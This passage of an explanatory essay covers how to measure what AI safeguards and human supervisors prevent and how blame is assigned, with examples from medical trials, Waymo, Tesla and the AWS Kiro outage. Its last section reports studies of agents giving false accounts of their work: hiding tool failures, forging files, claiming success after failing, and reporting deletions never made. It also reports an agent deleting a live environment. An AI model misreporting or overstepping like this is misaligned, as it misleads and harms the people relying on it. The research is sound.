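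A trial of breast cancer screening gave a more ambiguous result. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomized 105,934 Swedish women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI marked suspicious areas and decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a clear result, are closer to the harm that screening should prevent. Their rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial shows that AI can reduce radiologists' workload without missing many more cancers, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

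Other trials have counted diagnoses. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, describes a trial where AI analysis of heart tracings raised the share of patients newly diagnosed with a weakly pumping heart from 1.6 to 2.1 percent. In another, a computer-generated warning sign for dementia did not increase diagnoses when doctors used it alone. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of the 1,357 AI medical devices authorized in the United States.

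### How large a trial has to be

The number of cases a trial needs rises steeply as harm gets rarer. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harm from $p_0$ to $p_1$, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}$$

cases. Agweyu and colleagues wanted to be able to detect a halving of treatment failures from 2 percent to 1, for which the formula gives about 2,300 patients per group. They aimed for 9,000 in total, because some patients drop out and because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. They report that detecting modest differences in rarer events would take over 100,000 patients. Only 31 of the patients they analysed died or went into hospital.

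Now suppose that software agents destroy important data in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and a safeguard halves that rate. The formula gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0001 + 0.00005)}{0.00005^2} \approx 470{,}000$$

tasks per group, or 940,000 altogether. A large company might run that many. But the unprotected group would suffer about 47 losses and the protected group about 24, so the company would have to accept some 23 losses that the safeguard would have prevented. These numbers of losses stay almost the same however rare the harm is, because the required sample grows as the rate falls. A company might accept 23 lost test files as the price of good evidence. It could hardly accept 23 lost customer databases.

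A holdout can need far fewer cases because it samples only those the safeguard flags. In the Stripe example, 40 percent of released payments did harm, so 50 releases were enough for a rough answer. But a holdout doesn't measure harm the safeguard causes outside the cases it flags, such as by slowing down every task.

### Alerts that nobody saw

During the first Nairobi study, AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians who didn't have access to it, recording the alerts they would have received. This let Korom and colleagues compare how often visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert. By the end of the study, about 40 percent of visits without the tool and 20 percent of visits with it ended that way.

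In the first weeks, however, the rate was 35 to 40 percent in both groups. Clinicians could see the alerts but mostly didn't act on them, or the alerts arrived too late. The groups diverged only after Penda made the software faster, coached its staff and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. Counting each silent alert as an error the tool would prevent would have greatly overestimated its effect in those first weeks. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that running a system silently can test its accuracy on incoming cases but can't directly establish that clinicians would decide differently.

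Two deaths show the same gap. A young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the system recorded several red alerts but did not show them to the clinician. Korom and colleagues count this among the cases where a visible alert, if followed, might have prevented the lapse. In the group where alerts were visible, an infant with low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool had recommended giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw that alert.

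Silent running is more informative for a safeguard that blocks actions by itself, because the safeguard's effect doesn't depend on anyone heeding a warning. The silent run is then a holdout in which every flagged case goes through, so it can show which blocks would have prevented harm, but the company suffers all of those harms. Silent running makes most sense for a new safeguard while an older one is still active.

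The chest-pain case also raises the question of who should see a silent alert about an immediate danger. Penda had good reason to test the tool before relying on it, and patients in the comparison group received Penda's normal care. Still, an independent monitor could watch for the most serious alerts and intervene. That would weaken the comparison slightly, but the added safety seems worth it. Standards for silent trials are unsettled. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review found huge variation in how researchers run them and what they measure.

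### People adapt to safeguards

AI Consult changed how clinicians worked even before it gave them advice in a given visit. The share of visits in which its first alert was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45 to 50 percent among those without it. Korom and colleagues think the clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. If so, the tool was preventing more errors while issuing fewer warnings, and a count of alerts would have made its benefit appear to shrink.

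Safeguards can also make people careless. An engineer who approves an agent's commands may start skimming them, expecting a permission check to catch anything dangerous. If the company secretly releases a few flagged commands as a holdout, they will do more harm than they would at a company with no check, where the engineer would still read carefully. The holdout then exaggerates how much harm the check prevents. If the company instead tells a random half of its teams that they have no check, the comparison includes the extra care those teams take.

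Such a comparison works only if the groups stay separate. Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who had the tool for one patient would remember its advice when treating the next. Even so, clinicians in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could talk to each other, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was.

*Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* describes a simpler design, in which a hospital switched its software on and off on alternate days. Doctors had to revise 5.7 percent of diagnoses with the software and 8.6 percent without it. With only 667 examinations, the difference could be due to chance, and what doctors learned on one day could carry over to the next. The group without AI also included examinations done during technical failures, when the software was scheduled to be on.

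### Agents that can delete data or send money

For an agent that can delete data, replay should come first. Each time a command is blocked, the company saves a copy of the system as it was at that moment, cuts the copy off from the network and runs the command there. Before the test, engineers should remove any live passwords from the copy, because a script that still holds the key to a real database can delete its data. They can also restore the data from backups, which shows whether the backups would have worked and how long recovery would have taken.

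Unlike replay, a holdout can show how people would have reacted, for example whether a colleague would have noticed the missing files before anyone needed them. The company can run one if it makes deletion reversible. It lets a random share of the flagged deletions through but moves the files to a locked store for 30 days instead of erasing them. The files appear deleted to the agent and everyone else. If a program fails or a customer complains, the company restores the files and records a harm. Even this is too risky for some data, since an hour without a hospital's patient records could injure someone.

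Payments are harder to replay, because a simulated bank might not question a suspicious transfer that a real bank would. The Stripe method suits an agent's small payments. If the company releases 50 flagged payments averaging $40 each and 20 are wrong, it loses about $800, and it can reimburse anyone else who lost money. The company should lower the chance of release as the amount rises and set it to zero above some limit. A flagged $500,000 transfer with a 1 percent chance of release has an expected loss of at most $5,000, but the actual loss could be the full $500,000.

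A holdout can't estimate anything about large payments if they have no chance of release, because no weighting can make the small payments represent them. The company should report the large payments separately. It can phone the account's owner to ask whether the transfer was intended. The answer shows whether the threat was real, but not whether the bank would have stopped the transfer.

To measure the effect of a new safeguard as a whole, a company can randomize the order in which teams receive it. Critical Care Reviews describes a trial of hospital sepsis alerts that worked this way, with wards in five hospitals switching in stages from hidden alerts to visible ones until every ward had them. This design is easiest to defend when the company couldn't have equipped everyone at once, because then the experiment doesn't delay protection on average. Analysts also have to separate the safeguard's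 effect from other changes over the same months, including, for agents, new versions of the underlying model.

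## Counting what human supervisors save and what they are blamed for

A company can withhold a permission check from half its teams to measure what the check prevents. It can hardly tell half its test drivers to keep their hands off the wheel, so it has to estimate what human supervisors prevent in some other way. Incident records usually omit mistakes that a supervisor stops in time, which means part of the system's apparent safety is due to the supervisor.

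### Takeovers in Phoenix

In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with a trained operator in the driver's seat. During those miles, and another 65,000 with nobody at the wheel, the cars came into contact with a vehicle, person or object 20 times. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) estimated that there would have been 27 more contacts, for a total of 47, if the operators had never taken over.

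For each takeover, they gave a simulator the car's sensor recordings and its position and speed just beforehand, then let the software drive on for a few seconds. They used the software version that was in the car that day, because Waymo had used these takeovers to improve later versions, which would have done misleadingly well. They then checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.

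An overlap doesn't always mean a crash, because the other person might have reacted. Suppose the software starts slowing for a pedestrian on the sidewalk, and the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again. The driver behind didn't need to brake, but might have if the software had kept slowing. So whenever there was an overlap, Schwall and colleagues replaced the other person's recorded path with a model of how people brake or swerve, and counted a contact only if there was still an overlap.

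In two of the 20 actual contacts, the operator had taken over and made the collision milder than it would otherwise have been. Schwall and colleagues count those two by their simulated outcomes, so their totals are 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones.

| Severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Some chance of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Airbag deployed, or would have | 3 | 5 |
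| Total | 18 | 29 |

The operators also changed the kinds of crash that Waymo's cars had. In the study, 14 of the 16 rear-end collisions actually happened, while 14 of the 15 angled collisions, in which vehicles cross or turn into each other's paths, happened only in simulation. An operator can brake for a truck that runs a stop sign but can do little about someone who drives into the back of a stopped car. Someone who read only the record of actual collisions would conclude that Waymo's cars were mainly hit from behind and had little trouble at intersections.

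Nearly all of the 47 contacts involved a mistake by another road user, so the operators were mostly handling other people's mistakes better than the software would have, rather than correcting the software's own. They also took over far more often than they needed to, since more than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no simulated contact, which implies over 29,000 takeovers. Counting every takeover as a rescue would exaggerate the operators' contribution about a thousandfold, while counting none would leave out more than half of the contacts.

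The simulation probably counts too few rescues because its models, like NIEON, produce only one response in each situation. Suppose that in 100 close calls a typical driver would have braked just in time, but one driver in ten would have been too slow. The simulation would count no contacts, although the expected number is 10. Schwall and colleagues mention that they could have calculated probabilities but chose the simpler method, and they call such simulations "informative, but not definitive."

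They work for Waymo, and outsiders can't inspect the models. But the result more than doubles the number of contacts involving Waymo's cars, so it seems unlikely to be self-serving. Waymo also seems to take such figures seriously. In a companion paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company says it compares collision rates estimated this way with human benchmarks and considers neither simulation nor road driving sufficient on its own.

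Driverless cars also have human supervisors, who work from an office. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often remote staff step in to help their cars, and every one refused to say. Waymo's crash rates for its driverless fleet therefore describe the software and the remote staff together. They are the right measure for a claim about the service, but a claim about the software alone would require knowing how many crashes the staff prevented, which may be very few.

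### Code review and approval prompts

People commonly supervise software agents in two ways. In code review, an engineer reads a change before it goes live. With approval prompts, the agent asks a person before running a command. Both leave records of what the person rejected, so a company can do for its agents roughly what Waymo did for its cars.

Suppose a company's AI agents submit 10,000 code changes in a year. Reviewers approve 9,200 as submitted and reject or rewrite the other 800. Six of the approved changes cause outages. Engineers then draw 100 of the 800 at random, test the agents' original versions on an isolated copy of the system, and find that 4 would have caused an outage. At that rate, about 32 of the 800 would have caused outages.

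| | Changes | Outages |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as submitted | 9,200 | 6 |
| Rejected or rewritten | 800 | 32 (estimated, had they gone live) |
| All | 10,000 | 38 |

Because the sample contains only four outages, the 95 percent interval around the estimate of 32 extends from 9 to 79. Even so, a manager who sees six outages in 10,000 changes and drops code review to save money should expect at least twice as many outages next year, and probably about six times as many.

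The engineers should leave the automated tests running on the copy, because those would have caught some of the faulty changes without a reviewer. They should also look for outages that a reviewer's rewrite caused and the agent's original would not have, and attribute those to the reviewer, just as Waymo argued in 2018 that its test driver had caused the crash in Mountain View.

Approval prompts are a little harder to score, because the agent might have done almost anything after the command the person refused. Engineers can restore the system to that moment, let the agent continue unsupervised, and repeat this 20 times. If the agent destroys live data in 5 of the 20 runs, the refusal counts as a quarter of a rescue, and forty such refusals add up to ten rescues. Repeated runs provide the probabilities that Schwall and colleagues left out, and they are much easier to do with an agent than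 with a car.

The agent in these runs should have the settings it would have without human supervision. An agent told to ask before every command may propose risky ones because its instructions imply that someone will check them, and a company that removed the approval prompts would presumably change those instructions too.

### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, was interrupted for 13 hours, the Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused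 Outage on Humans* says the newspaper's sources described the agent as working autonomously when it ran into a problem and chose this solution.

Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the story appeared, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI." A role, the set of permissions that determines what a person or program can do, was misconfigured and presumably allowed too much. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with an engineer typing commands by hand. The interruption affected one service in one region, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon called the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage involving AI tools "entirely false."

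Amazon gave further reasons in a statement to the trade publication CRN. *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that AWS considered it a coincidence that AI tools were involved, and that AWS pointed out that Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action unless the user changes that setting. AWS has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, so a second person has to agree before anyone can change live systems.

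The two accounts are compatible, because the Financial Times described what the agent did and Amazon described its permissions. In its rebuttal, Amazon didn't mention the deletion, so it neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro chose it.

Amazon later responded in a similar way to reports about outages on its shopping site. It wrote that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was "unrelated to AI." But it also explained that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It is hard to accept that the cause was unrelated to AI, because the engineer presumably would not have made the mistake if the tool had given accurate advice. The outdated wiki was also a cause, as was whatever allowed one team's error to spread so far.

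### Remote operators in Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi crash reports to NHTSA include several crashes in which a human was plainly driving. Tesla withheld the description of every crash in these reports until May 2026, when it released all 17 descriptions. Electrek reproduced them in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

Remote operators were driving in two of the crashes. In July 2025, a Tesla stopped at the side of an Austin street and didn't move again, so the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote operator took control, turned left, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

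*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) sorts the 17 crashes by type. In eight of the 15 without a remote operator, another road user ran into the Tesla, which was standing still in six of them. In the other seven, the Tesla hit something. Most of those seven came from the software's trouble with fixed objects, such as a curb, an electrical pole or a parked tow truck, and in one the Tesla hit a dog that ran into the road.

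More remote-operator crashes have happened since. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes one in which the operator hit a tree stump at 2 mph while trying to get a car out of a dead-end road. In August, operators drove into a parked SUV in Dallas and a dumpster in Austin, both at about walking pace or less. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports five such crashes among 43 by November. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took over.

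Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, stresses that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This has to be true, because crash reports contain only crashes. If remote operators had crashed five cars, the reports would look the same whether they had also freed 5,000 stuck cars or none. In the Houston article, Electrek acknowledges that nobody can calculate a rate, since Tesla doesn't disclose how often operators intervene. Tesla told Senator Markey that operators take direct control only in "rare cases", once every other option has failed, as quoted in Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*.

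The attribution also depends on which part of a report someone reads. Motorhead found that Tesla marked its self-driving system "verified engaged" in its reports of all five crashes, although a person was driving according to the descriptions. A researcher who counts by that field will attribute the five crashes to the software, while one who reads the descriptions will attribute them to the operators.

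The July crash, in which a remote operator drove a stopped Tesla into a fence, would not have happened if the operator had left the car alone or if the software had been able to continue by itself. Tesla also chose remote driving to rescue stuck cars. Waymo says its remote staff give advice that the car can reject, and that their one tool for moving a stuck car, at 2 mph with fixed steering angles, has never been used outside training. An operator who can see only what the cameras show may also miss things that a driver on the spot would notice. Tesla described the Houston tree stump as hidden.

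### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled. The term refers to the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash, absorbing the force to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human operator instead protects the technology and its makers. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which the pilots suddenly had to take over from the automation in a confusing situation.

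The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is probably the best-known example involving AI. An Uber test car in self-driving mode killed her on the night of March 18, 2018, as she walked her bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had designed that software to wait a second before any emergency manoeuvre, to avoid braking for false alarms. The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down at her phone. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

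Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Elish's theory would predict this outcome.

Elish's idea explains why only Vasquez faced charges, but Vasquez was still at fault. Uber paid her to watch the road, and federal investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly. They gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. They also listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak oversight of operators, and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works.

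A supervisor's mistake can also undo something the system got right. On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's software had caused earlier incidents of this kind, and the company had agreed to a recall the month before (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). This time the car had stopped, and it would presumably have stayed there if the agent had said yes.

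The software contributed even in this case. Senator Markey's office notes that every company it asked claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but this car followed such advice.

### Whom people blame

Experimental evidence is mixed on whether people blame the nearest human, so a company may not always be able to shift responsibility just by mentioning one. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites two studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than the humans involved. In the paper's own experiments, participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money, then rated from 0 to 100 how far the AI and its user had each caused the losses. The researchers varied who chose the goal (making money) and who chose the method (hacking).

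| Who chose what | AI's rating as a cause | User's rating as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 62 | 82 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 80 | 51 |
| AI chose both | 78 | 48 |

The middle row resembles the Financial Times account of the AWS interruption, in which engineers gave Kiro some work and the agent decided to delete the environment. On this evidence, most people who heard that account would probably consider the agent the main cause. If they heard Amazon's version, in which a person set the permissions wrongly and the tool was incidental, they might well choose the person instead.

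The ratings in each row add up to more than 100 because participants rated the AI and the user separately and could treat both as causes. When the user chose the goal and the method, participants thought that removing the user or removing the AI would have been about equally likely to avoid the losses, but they still rated the user as more of a cause. Their ratings seem to combine what made a difference with who made a free choice. Counting failures fairly requires answering those two questions separately.

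In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause of the harm, even though developers are far removed from it. Adding the developer also lowered the user's causal rating but not the AI's. When Amazon described the AWS outage as "user error, not AI error", it named only two possible causes and left out the developer. Amazon had developed the AI and also employed the users.

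The participants were judging a fictional crime, and nobody in the story was supervising the AI, so the numbers don't directly apply to test drivers or code reviewers. People may also misjudge failures they took part in themselves. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people command aircraft in a naval battle game with advice from two AI agents, one for attack and one for defence. Players saw their final score only after a series of decisions. After a bad result, they often blamed the wrong agent and changed decisions that had little to do with the loss. An engineer's memory of what went wrong during a long agent task may be no more reliable, which is a reason to rely on logs and replays.

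### The same test for successes and failures

A company that wants to treat failures and successes equally can start by asking the same questions about both. If it credits its agent with preventing an outage because an engineer would have missed the fault, then when the agent causes an outage, it should ask what the same engineer would have done. It should make this comparison before asking whether the supervisor had the information, time and authority to intervene.

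Many attribution rules would fail at the first step. Suppose the company with 10,000 code changes blames every outage on whoever approved the change. All six outages then count as human error, and the agents would have a perfect record however bad their code was, because nothing goes live without someone's approval. If the rule blames reviewers for six failures, it also has to credit them with 32 rescues.

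If the Financial Times account of the AWS interruption is right, changing two things, one at a time, gives the following results.

| | Role allowed the deletion | Role did not allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro chose to delete the environment | Interruption | No interruption |
| Kiro chose another solution | No interruption | No interruption |

The interruption required both the deletion and the misconfigured role, so Amazon is right that the role was a cause but wrong to conclude that the AI was not. Likewise, in the earlier example, it would be odd to say that Google's analysts found the flaw and Big Sleep had nothing to do with it.

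To judge whether using Kiro made the interruption more likely, we need to know how often an engineer would have deleted the environment in the same situation. Amazon's best argument, that any tool or any engineer could have done the same, doesn't establish this. Amazon could test it by giving 100 engineers the same problem on a copy of the system, with the same excessive permissions, and running Kiro 100 times under the same conditions. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 5 of the engineers deleted the environment. If Kiro deleted it in 60 runs, using Kiro instead of an engineer would have made the interruption 12 times as likely. If Kiro deleted it in 5 runs, Amazon could fairly say that the agent was no worse than a person.

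If Kiro gets no blame for the deletion because "any tool could have done it", the same reasoning must apply to credit. Suppose Kiro had found the misconfigured role before anything went wrong, and Amazon had announced that its agent prevented an outage. Any security scanner or engineer could have found the role too, so Kiro would get no credit for finding it.

A supervisor needs information, time and authority to stop a harmful action. Information means that the person can see what is about to happen. An approval prompt that shows only the first three lines of a 300-line script doesn't provide it if there is a deletion on line 200. Time means enough time to understand and act. An engineer who gets 400 prompts a day would need more than two hours to spend even 20 seconds on each. Authority means that the person can refuse in practice, without, for example, having to call a manager at night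 to stop a routine task.

It's unclear how the engineers in the AWS case would do on this test. CRN reports that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but users can turn that off for some actions, and the Financial Times wrote only that engineers "allowed" the changes. If an engineer saw a request to delete the environment and approved it, that engineer had the information and the authority, and bears much of the responsibility. If someone had given Kiro general permission beforehand, nobody had a chance to stop this deletion, and the mistake was trusting the agent with that much access. The agent's log and approval settings would show which happened. It would also help to know who configured the role, since that may have been someone else.

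Vasquez had the authority to brake and would have had the information and the time if she had been watching the road. She was therefore at fault under this test, and the investigators also found her at fault. But the test can be too harsh on supervisors whose job is to stay alert for hours while almost nothing goes wrong. Safety investigators can also use the substitution test, in which they consider whether another competent person in the same position would probably have done the same.

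A company that uses software agents can measure how reliably its engineers catch dangerous commands. It could plant 50 dangerous but disabled commands among the ordinary approval prompts over several weeks and count how many the engineers refuse. If they refuse 45, an engineer who approves a live one has probably been careless. If they refuse only 10, most engineers would have approved it too, and the company should attribute the failure mainly to how it set up the supervision.

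The attribution influences what gets repaired. Peer review should make it harder for a misconfigured role to reach live systems, so Amazon's response makes sense for the cause it accepted. But some roles have to allow deletion because engineers sometimes need it. If Kiro tends to delete environments when it runs into problems, it could do so again under a correctly configured role.

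## Checking an agent's own account of what it did

Amazon can check Kiro's log, but most people who use an agent rely on its own summary and never open the log. Psychologists have long found that people tend to take credit for successes and blame circumstances for failures, and researchers have begun to test whether agents do the same.

### Credit and blame

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that 764 people had already played. Two players forage among nine locations, and locations with larger rewards also carry a higher risk of attack by a predator. Each player picks a location, the pair forages at the midpoint between the two, and they share the reward or the loss equally. Each player then rates their own share of the credit after a success, or of the blame after an attack, from 0 (all the partner's) to 1 (all their own).

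The researchers had 800 agents, all built on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B model, play the game in pairs. On average, an agent's share of the credit was 0.031 higher than its share of the blame. For people the gap was 0.081, so the agents had the same bias but it was less than half as large.

The agents' average gap is small partly because they chose an even split in 74 percent of rounds. If even splits were equally common after successes and attacks, the gap in the other rounds averaged about 0.12. Among people, the bias came mostly from the more cautious partner, who took 47 percent of the credit but only 30 percent of the blame. Among agents, it came from the riskier partner, who took 66 percent of the credit and 57 percent of the blame, while the cautious partner took 43 percent of each.

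This is weak evidence about the agents companies use now. Okada and colleagues tested only Llama-3.3-70B, which dates from 2024. They also paired agents only with other agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would shift blame onto an engineer who supervises it.

In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model judges a failure differently depending on its role. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of failures with deliberately unclear causes, such as a timeout that could have come from slow servers or a bad setting. In half the accounts an agent was working for a person, and in the rest it was working with another agent. Each model judged every failure twice, once as the agent that did the work and once as an outside auditor. It had to choose between the agent's error and an external cause, such as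 vague instructions. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how often each model blamed the agent.

| Model | Working for a person: judged as participant | Working for a person: judged as auditor | Working with an agent: judged as participant | Working with an agent: judged as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95% | 99% | 45% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 96% | 39% | 62% |
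| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 96% | 37% | 55% |
| QwQ-32B | 77% | 92% | 32% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 94% | 43% | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 80% | 35% | 61% |

Every model was easier on the agent when judging as the participant. But the two newest models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, blamed themselves the most when the alternative was to blame a person or the person's instructions. GPT-5.1 blamed itself in 95 percent of those cases, but in only 45 percent when the other party was an agent.

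The causes of these failures were unclear by design, so a model that nearly always blames itself isn't necessarily more honest. A company that believed such a model would keep trying to fix its agent even when the company's vague instructions were the problem. GPT-5.1 also wrote the cases, which may have affected its verdicts.

In a second test, Li and colleagues used financial and database questions where the researchers knew whether the agent had lacked the necessary evidence or had reasoned badly from it. Three larger models, asked to judge from both roles, diagnosed the failure correctly in only 34 to 56 percent of cases. So an agent's explanation of its own failure is weak evidence even when it isn't self-serving. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models also rate the same action more leniently when it appears as their own.

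### Reports that contradict the record

Whether an agent opened a file is a matter of fact, even though how to divide the blame for a failure is often debatable. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks deliberately made impossible to complete as instructed, for instance by disabling the file-reading tool. An honest agent would have reported the problem. The researchers were lenient, counting an agent as honest if it disclosed its real source or hinted that it had made something up.

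| Problem | Average share of cases in which the agent hid it | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The file wouldn't open | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file wouldn't open, and the agent used a similar one | 54% | 3–90% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | 72% | 30–98% |
| The file didn't exist | 61% | 0–83% |

When the file didn't exist, the agents forged it in 45 percent of cases on average and saved the forgery on the user's computer. The zero in the last row is for GPT-5, which often wrote such a file too but always labelled the contents as synthetic. But when a file wouldn't open, GPT-5 hid the problem 63 percent of the time.

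All of those models are from 2025 or earlier. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, seven of them released since July 2026, on 477 tasks in simulated apps, such as email, shopping and payments. Each task put the agent under pressure, such as an official-looking notice, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. An AI judge compared the agent's reports with a record of what it had done. A report counted as deceptive if it materially misled the user, whatever the reason.

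| Model | Share of runs with a deceptive report |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.7% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8% |

In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of searches and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the ones the user wanted gone. Most of the misleading reports were plain false statements like this. Omissions were rarer, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the songs it had added to a playlist but didn't mention that it had given up on removing others.

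Claude Opus 5's rate of zero comes from 472 runs, so its true rate could be as high as 0.8 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models tested, judged the runs and gave no firm verdict on 15 percent of GPT-6 Astra's. The tasks were designed to elicit misreporting, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary work.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations without that kind of pressure. The agents failed in 1,730 of them and claimed success in 616 of those failures, or 36 percent. That share ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If the agents also claimed success whenever they succeeded, about 7 percent of their claims of success were false.

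Agents claimed success in 45 percent of failed airline tasks and 48 percent of failed retail tasks, but in only 3 percent of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Advani cautions that other differences between the tasks might explain the gap.

Another experiment isolated the effect of tool output on an agent's account. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made the tool return nothing usable. The model never misreported the result when the tool signalled an error, but 45 percent of its answers were dishonest when the tool signalled success and the value was blanked out. That figure includes answers that repeated the blank as if it were the balance, as well as any that invented a number. It was the highest rate among six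 faults of this type, which averaged 19 percent.

Agents also exaggerate outside of experiments. In the AI Village, a long-running project, agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and a shared group chat. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how Claude agents there built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and emailed charities about it. Heifer International declined it. One agent then told the others that Heifer had "validated" the tool. After dozens of emails, another was claiming that Heifer was deploying it globally, although that agent's own notes recorded the rejection. The same agent claimed to be winning at mahjong when it hadn't matched any pieces.

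Gemini 2.5 Pro, another agent in the Village, blamed interface bugs for its own mistakes in pressing buttons, and eventually gave up. Yet Tekofsky considers it the most honest agent there, partly because its emails were accurate. An agent can apparently be reliable about the outside world but wrong about why it failed. Tekofsky picked out these examples, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

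### From false reports to claims of prevented harm

No published study appears to measure how often agents are right when they claim to have prevented harm. The closest study is about harm that agents caused. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open models database tasks with hidden hazards. The agents wrongly changed or deleted data in 739 runs. In 123 of those runs they left no report, nearly always because they had reached the step limit. At least 26 of the 616 reports they did leave, or 4 percent, missed or denied the change. The true number could be higher, because the researchers reread only the reports that their software had flagged.

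Agents can also make harm sound worse than it is. Kaya and colleagues report that in July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database and told him that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback restored the data. An agent that misjudges whether a completed deletion can be reversed could make the same mistake about a deletion it prevented, and so overstate the harm it prevented.

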